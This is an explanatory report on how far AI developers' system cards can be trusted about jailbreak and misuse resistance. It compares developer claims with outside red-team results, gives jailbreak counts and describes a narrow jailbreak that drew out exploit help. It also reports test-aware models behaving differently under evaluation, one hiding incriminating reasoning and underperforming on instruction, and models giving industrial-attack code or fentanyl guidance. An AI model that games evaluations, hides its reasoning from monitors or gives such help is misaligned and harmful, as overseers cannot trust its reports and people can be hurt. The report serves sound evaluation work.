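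At the time, Anthropic described the evidence as a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" (quoted in Willison, 2026). It understood that the government had received one potential jailbreak, which involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Neither account connects the order with Pliny's claim. Officials may have seen the posts, but there is no evidence that they acted on them.

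Amazon's report went through more of the checks in the table than Pliny's claim did. Anthropic gave the same work to weaker models, and several, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. This suggests that the jailbreak gave an attacker little that wasn't already available, at least for those vulnerabilities. These results don't show whether the same method could have found harder ones that only Fable could identify.

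Researchers at CAISI tested two versions of Fable's safeguards, from before and after Anthropic added a classifier to block the method. Anthropic reports that the researchers found both versions "extraordinarily strong". The government lifted the controls on June 30.

The suspension is a poor guide to how Fable compares with its rivals. It followed one narrow jailbreak in a model whose unusual hacking ability had already drawn official attention. A few weeks later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable but hundreds for Grok 4.5.

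## Deciding how far to rely on a developer's own account

Outsiders can't repeat most of the misuse tests in a system card, because developers keep the prompts private. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust a company that both ran the tests and sells the model.

### What developers choose to publish

A developer first decides whether to publish anything at all. xAI released Grok 4 in 2025 with no safety report. A year later, SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5 on July 9 without a card, according to *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026). The card is dated July 14.

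Google did something similar in early 2026, when it upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini built for hard reasoning problems, and published no safety results at first. According to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google said the upgrade didn't trigger its safety framework's requirements, but that it had run extra tests and would share them. The same article quotes Nathan Calvin complaining that companies that do nothing "get a free pass", while those that disclose risks get scrutiny. Readers make this problem worse if they mark a model down for every weakness its developer admits.

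Developers also choose what to emphasise. In xAI's *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.5, coding takes up seven pages and jailbreaks less than one. The company compares Grok with rival models in almost every test of coding, engineering and office work, but in only one misuse test. Anthropic compares the hacking ability of Mythos 5 with that of GPT-5.5, but its tables of harmful requests include only Claude models. FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that developers usually compare a model's safeguards with those of the previous version, which shows whether they improved but not whether they are good.

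Such comparisons can miss a slow decline, like this one in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, where 1 is the safest score:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests about violent wrongdoing | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.940 | 0.934 |
| Simulated conversations about self-harm | 0.955 | 0.977 | 0.868 | 0.856 |

OpenAI describes the GPT-5.6 models as similar to earlier ones on the set of tests that includes violent wrongdoing, except for gore. That is a fair description of the change from GPT-5.5 to Sol, but the share of unsafe answers about violent wrongdoing has risen from 2.5% to 6.6% since GPT-5.2. To its credit, OpenAI prints the older scores, so readers can check the summary. It gives no margins of error here, so part of the increase could be noise.

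### Retired tests and familiar attacks

Developers reasonably retire tests that have become too easy, but readers can then no longer follow a score over time. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped two older prompt injection tests because it considered them too easy for recent models. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 1.000 on one of them but only 0.910 on the other, where the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.897.

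Astra may well have scored almost perfectly on the second test, but OpenAI gives no final score where it announces the change. Publishing a final score on the old test alongside the first score on its replacement would let readers relate results on the two tests. The same problem can arise when a developer retires a misuse test.

Dropping a benchmark doesn't always make it harder to compare models' resistance to misuse. Anthropic no longer runs Cybench because its models do too well on it, but Cybench measures hacking skill, not what a model would refuse.

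Developers may also test a model with the kind of attack they used to train its defences. OpenAI partly guards against this by keeping some attackers out of training. This overlap is harder to rule out for one of Anthropic's best results. An automated attacker completed 73% of a set of short hacking tasks with Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, both with their default safeguards, but only 5% with Fable 5. Anthropic built this attacker as part of its work on its classifiers, which it trained on attacks from internal automated red-teamers. The 5% may partly reflect training against the same attacker. Results from outside testers, who bring their own methods, are better evidence of how Fable 5 would handle new attacks.

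### When a model recognises a test

Even a developer that tests and reports everything fairly can publish misleading figures if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises 40% of test conversations as tests and refuses every harmful request in them, but refuses only 90% of harmful requests elsewhere. The developer would report that the model fails to refuse 6% of harmful requests, but in real use it would fail to refuse 10%.

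Anthropic found significant rates of test awareness in Mythos 5 and reports that the model didn't always mention it in its reasoning. Counting the times a model writes "this looks like a test" would therefore undercount how often it recognises one. OpenAI found that Astra controls what it writes in its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does, and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Astra could also do badly in an evaluation without getting caught when OpenAI instructed it to. GPT-6.2 Astra later showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did.

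Much less is known about how test awareness affects refusals. Both companies discuss it mainly in connection with what a model might do on its own initiative, such as sabotage. Test awareness could increase refusals if the model acts as though it is being graded on safety, or reduce them if it treats the request as harmless because nothing is real. In an example of the latter from an automated audit in early 2026, the chat version of GPT-5.2 gave forbidden help on several subjects when its instructions described the setting as a safety evaluation, though the base version resisted.

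A model's awareness that it is being tested probably distorts static jailbreak scores less than scores on long conversations and agent tasks. An attacker who pastes in a copied jailbreak sends much the same text as a tester does, so the model has little basis for telling them apart. A staged conversation or a simulated office is easier to distinguish from the real thing. Outside testers face the same problem, because their scenarios can also look artificial.

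One remedy is to test on real conversations. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, removed GPT-5.5's last answer and had Sol write a new one. OpenAI predicted that Sol would break the content rules about as often as GPT-5.5. The one significant increase was in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers. When OpenAI used the method on GPT-5.5, the simulated and real rates typically differed by a factor of 1.2.

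Using real conversations gives a more realistic picture of ordinary use, but it provides little evidence about determined attackers. They make up a tiny share of traffic, and OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it train on their data, a setting that a careful criminal would turn off.

### Weaknesses that developers admit

Developers do publish results that make their models look bad. Anthropic reports on the opening pages of the Fable 5 card that the model had got worse at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm. The detailed figures show the share of multi-turn conversations in which each model behaved appropriately throughout:

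| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58% (± 14) | 96% (± 6) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% (± 10) | 85% (± 7) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% (± 9) | 82% (± 8) |

The margins of error in the first column are so wide that even the 16-point gap between Fable and Sonnet could be due to chance. Anthropic reported the decline anyway, and also reported that instructions on claude.ai largely fixed it.

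Anthropic also published a finding that weakens its main claim, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Within a few hours, AISI had a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single hacking questions. After about two more days, AISI could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, though not reliably through a long one. Another outside team, Trajectory Labs, attacked Opus 4.8 running with very similar safeguards. After spending five days adapting an earlier attack to the launch version, the team got the model to exploit a flaw in Firefox.

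OpenAI similarly admitted that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round of testing on GPT-5.6, and that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor than Sol's.

Results like these deserve more trust than favourable ones because a company has little reason to invent them, but they don't prove that the company has disclosed everything. A developer gains less by hiding a weakness that a government institute already knows about than by hiding one that only its own staff have seen. The self-harm result is better evidence of candour than the AISI results, because it came from Anthropic's own tests and outsiders might never have noticed it.

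### Public corrections

OpenAI revised Astra's health scores on September 22, 2026, 19 days after publishing the system card, because it had misconfigured the test. It noted the change at the top of the card. On September 9, it had also removed a chart comparing models and expanded its warnings about the alignment tests. OpenAI now warns that finding no failures in those tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

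Anthropic keeps a similar log for Fable 5. On June 25 it corrected the summary's rating of the risk that the model acts against human wishes from "low" to "very low", to match the main text. It also admitted that it had described a grading change it hadn't yet made when it ran the published tests.

These logs show that staff keep checking a card after release and will admit mistakes. But neither log, up to the end of September for Astra and late June for Fable 5, lists a change to a jailbreak or refusal rate. The companies may have got all of those rates right the first time, or errors in them may be harder to find. HealthBench, the health test that OpenAI corrected, is public, so outsiders can run it and notice a strange score, but they can't do that with a private set of jailbreaks.

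### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

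New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety information. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, including for false statements.

The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is binding. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter send regulators a detailed report on each of their most capable models. They need to publish only a summary, and only where that helps to assess or reduce risk. Under the AI Act, a developer that gives regulators incorrect or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

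These rules make it riskier for a developer to lie outright about a dangerous model, which is a reason to believe a specific factual claim such as "four outside teams found no qualifying jailbreak". They do much less to prevent selective testing, because none of the three sets of rules prescribes a standard list of attacks or a number of attempts. SpaceXAI's 0.73% compliance rate can be accurate even if one of the jailbreaks tested works most of the time.

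They also focus on the most serious harms. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Its ban on false statements therefore usually wouldn't cover a misleading score on self-harm or ordinary fraud.

Even for grave harms, a developer's legal compliance documents may deal mostly with what its models can do. In its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic sorts models into two tiers by how independently they can carry out a cyberattack, and it puts Mythos 5 in the lower tier. The tier helps determine which safeguards the model needs, but it doesn't show how well those safeguards resist a jailbreak.

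### Four cards and one outside test

FAR.AI's July test lets us check whether the cards pointed readers towards the right models. Google gave readers little information for judging how well Gemini 3.1 Pro resists misuse. It reported almost no change in text safety since Gemini 3 Pro. According to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, Google also disclosed that the model had reached an alert threshold for hacking ability, but this describes what the model can do rather than how well it resists misuse.

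| Model | What the developer claimed | What it tested | What a reader could conclude | Universal jailbreaks FAR.AI found (random search, expert) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Cyber safeguards "extremely difficult" to break | Bug bounties, outside teams, AISI, automated attacks | Experts can get some help, but copied jailbreaks should fail | 0, 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's most robust safeguards yet | Automated attacks, four outside teams, AISI | Strong for most attackers, but AISI could break it within hours | 0, 0 |
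| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Text safety close to Gemini 3 Pro's | Automated tests of content | Almost nothing about jailbreaks | 18, 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 0.73% compliance with jailbroken requests | A changing mix of known jailbreaks | Very hard to jailbreak | 63, 385 |

The system cards that give failure rates base them on different tests, so a ranking drawn from them depends on which figures the reader picks. Grok 4.5 would rank first if the reader compared its 0.73% on jailbroken requests with Fable 5's 3.1% on single harmful requests without a system prompt and GPT-5.6 Sol's 5.7% on severe biology requests. Other figures from the same cards could put Grok behind both, and it came last in FAR.AI's test.

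Readers would have done better to look at how each company had tested its safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI had given outside teams days or weeks to attack their safeguards, and both reported what those teams broke. A reader who gave this testing more weight than a low percentage would have ranked Fable 5 and Sol highest, as FAR.AI did. One of Anthropic's results came especially close to predicting the outcome. An outside partner had tried 30 public jailbreaks on single harmful requests about cyberattacks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them.

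The cards were less useful for telling apart the models within each pair. FAR.AI found more universal jailbreaks for Grok than for Gemini, although Grok's card would have made Grok look safer. FAR.AI's result for GPT-5.6 and Fable 5 was a tie. AISI got further with GPT-5.6, which might suggest that Fable is harder to break, but it warned that its work on Fable was rushed and not comparable with its other tests.

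Four models are far too few to show that this way of reading cards works. Someone who picked two of the four at random would have chosen the right pair one time in six. With eight models, four strong and four weak, a random guess would be right only one time in 70, so a correct answer would be much stronger evidence. Knowing the results also makes it easier to see which evidence mattered. In a proper test, readers would write down their rankings before the outside results appeared.

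A reader might also have picked the right pair without opening a system card, by asking which companies had been working on layered defences longest. Timm and colleagues attribute the best safeguards to more than a year of such work, and note that Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Opus 4 in May 2025 and OpenAI introduced its layered defences with ChatGPT agent that July.

FAR.AI also tested Fable 5 with the cyber classifier that Anthropic added after publishing the card. Another ranking offers some support, as F5 put Fable 5 at the top of its August security leaderboard and Grok 4.5 at the bottom. However, F5 sells AI security products, and its result doesn't show whether a reader would have reached the same order from the cards.

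### An automated audit compared with the cards

In early 2026, researchers compared the system cards for five Claude and GPT models with their own automated audit. They used Petri, a tool from Anthropic in which one AI model makes up a scenario and tries for up to 30 turns to get another model to break a rule. They split the document that sets out how Claude should behave into 205 rules and tested each one. Claude then reviewed the conversations the tool had flagged.

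Anthropic had reported that Claude Opus 4.5 refused all 150 malicious coding requests in one of its tests. In the audit, the same model wrote about 600 lines of working code for attacking industrial control systems, after a long conversation that built up a plausible reason for wanting it. Both results can be right, because a long conversation is a different kind of test, and even for requests of the same kind, 150 refusals in a row are consistent with a true failure rate of about 2%. The 100% refusal rate therefore can't be assumed to hold for malicious coding in general.

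The audit also tested models against OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec. The table gives the share of conversations with a confirmed violation:

| Model | Anthropic's rules | OpenAI's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.0% | 3.6% (medium reasoning) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.4% | 6.1% |

Claude did better than GPT on Anthropic's rules and slightly worse on OpenAI's, with 11 violations to GPT's 7 in 197 conversations each. That second difference could easily be chance. Some violations reflected disagreements between the companies about good behaviour. For instance, Claude revealed a business's hidden instructions when a user asked about them, which OpenAI's rules forbid. The rates show how much a company's rules can favour its own model, but not which model is harder to jailbreak, because many of the rules have nothing to do with misuse.

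The audit also has weaknesses. To save money, the researchers ran most scenarios only once, and they used Claude models as both attacker and reviewer. A second tool found violations that Petri had missed. The code for attacking industrial systems proves that Opus 4.5 could fail in this way, but it doesn't show how often this would happen.

The cards also contained failures that the audit didn't find. Petri found no cases of Claude Opus 4.6 violating Anthropic's absolute prohibitions, which cover the most dangerous kinds of help. Yet Anthropic had disclosed in the model's card that the model once recognised a chemical as fentanyl in its reasoning and still gave detailed guidance on making it.
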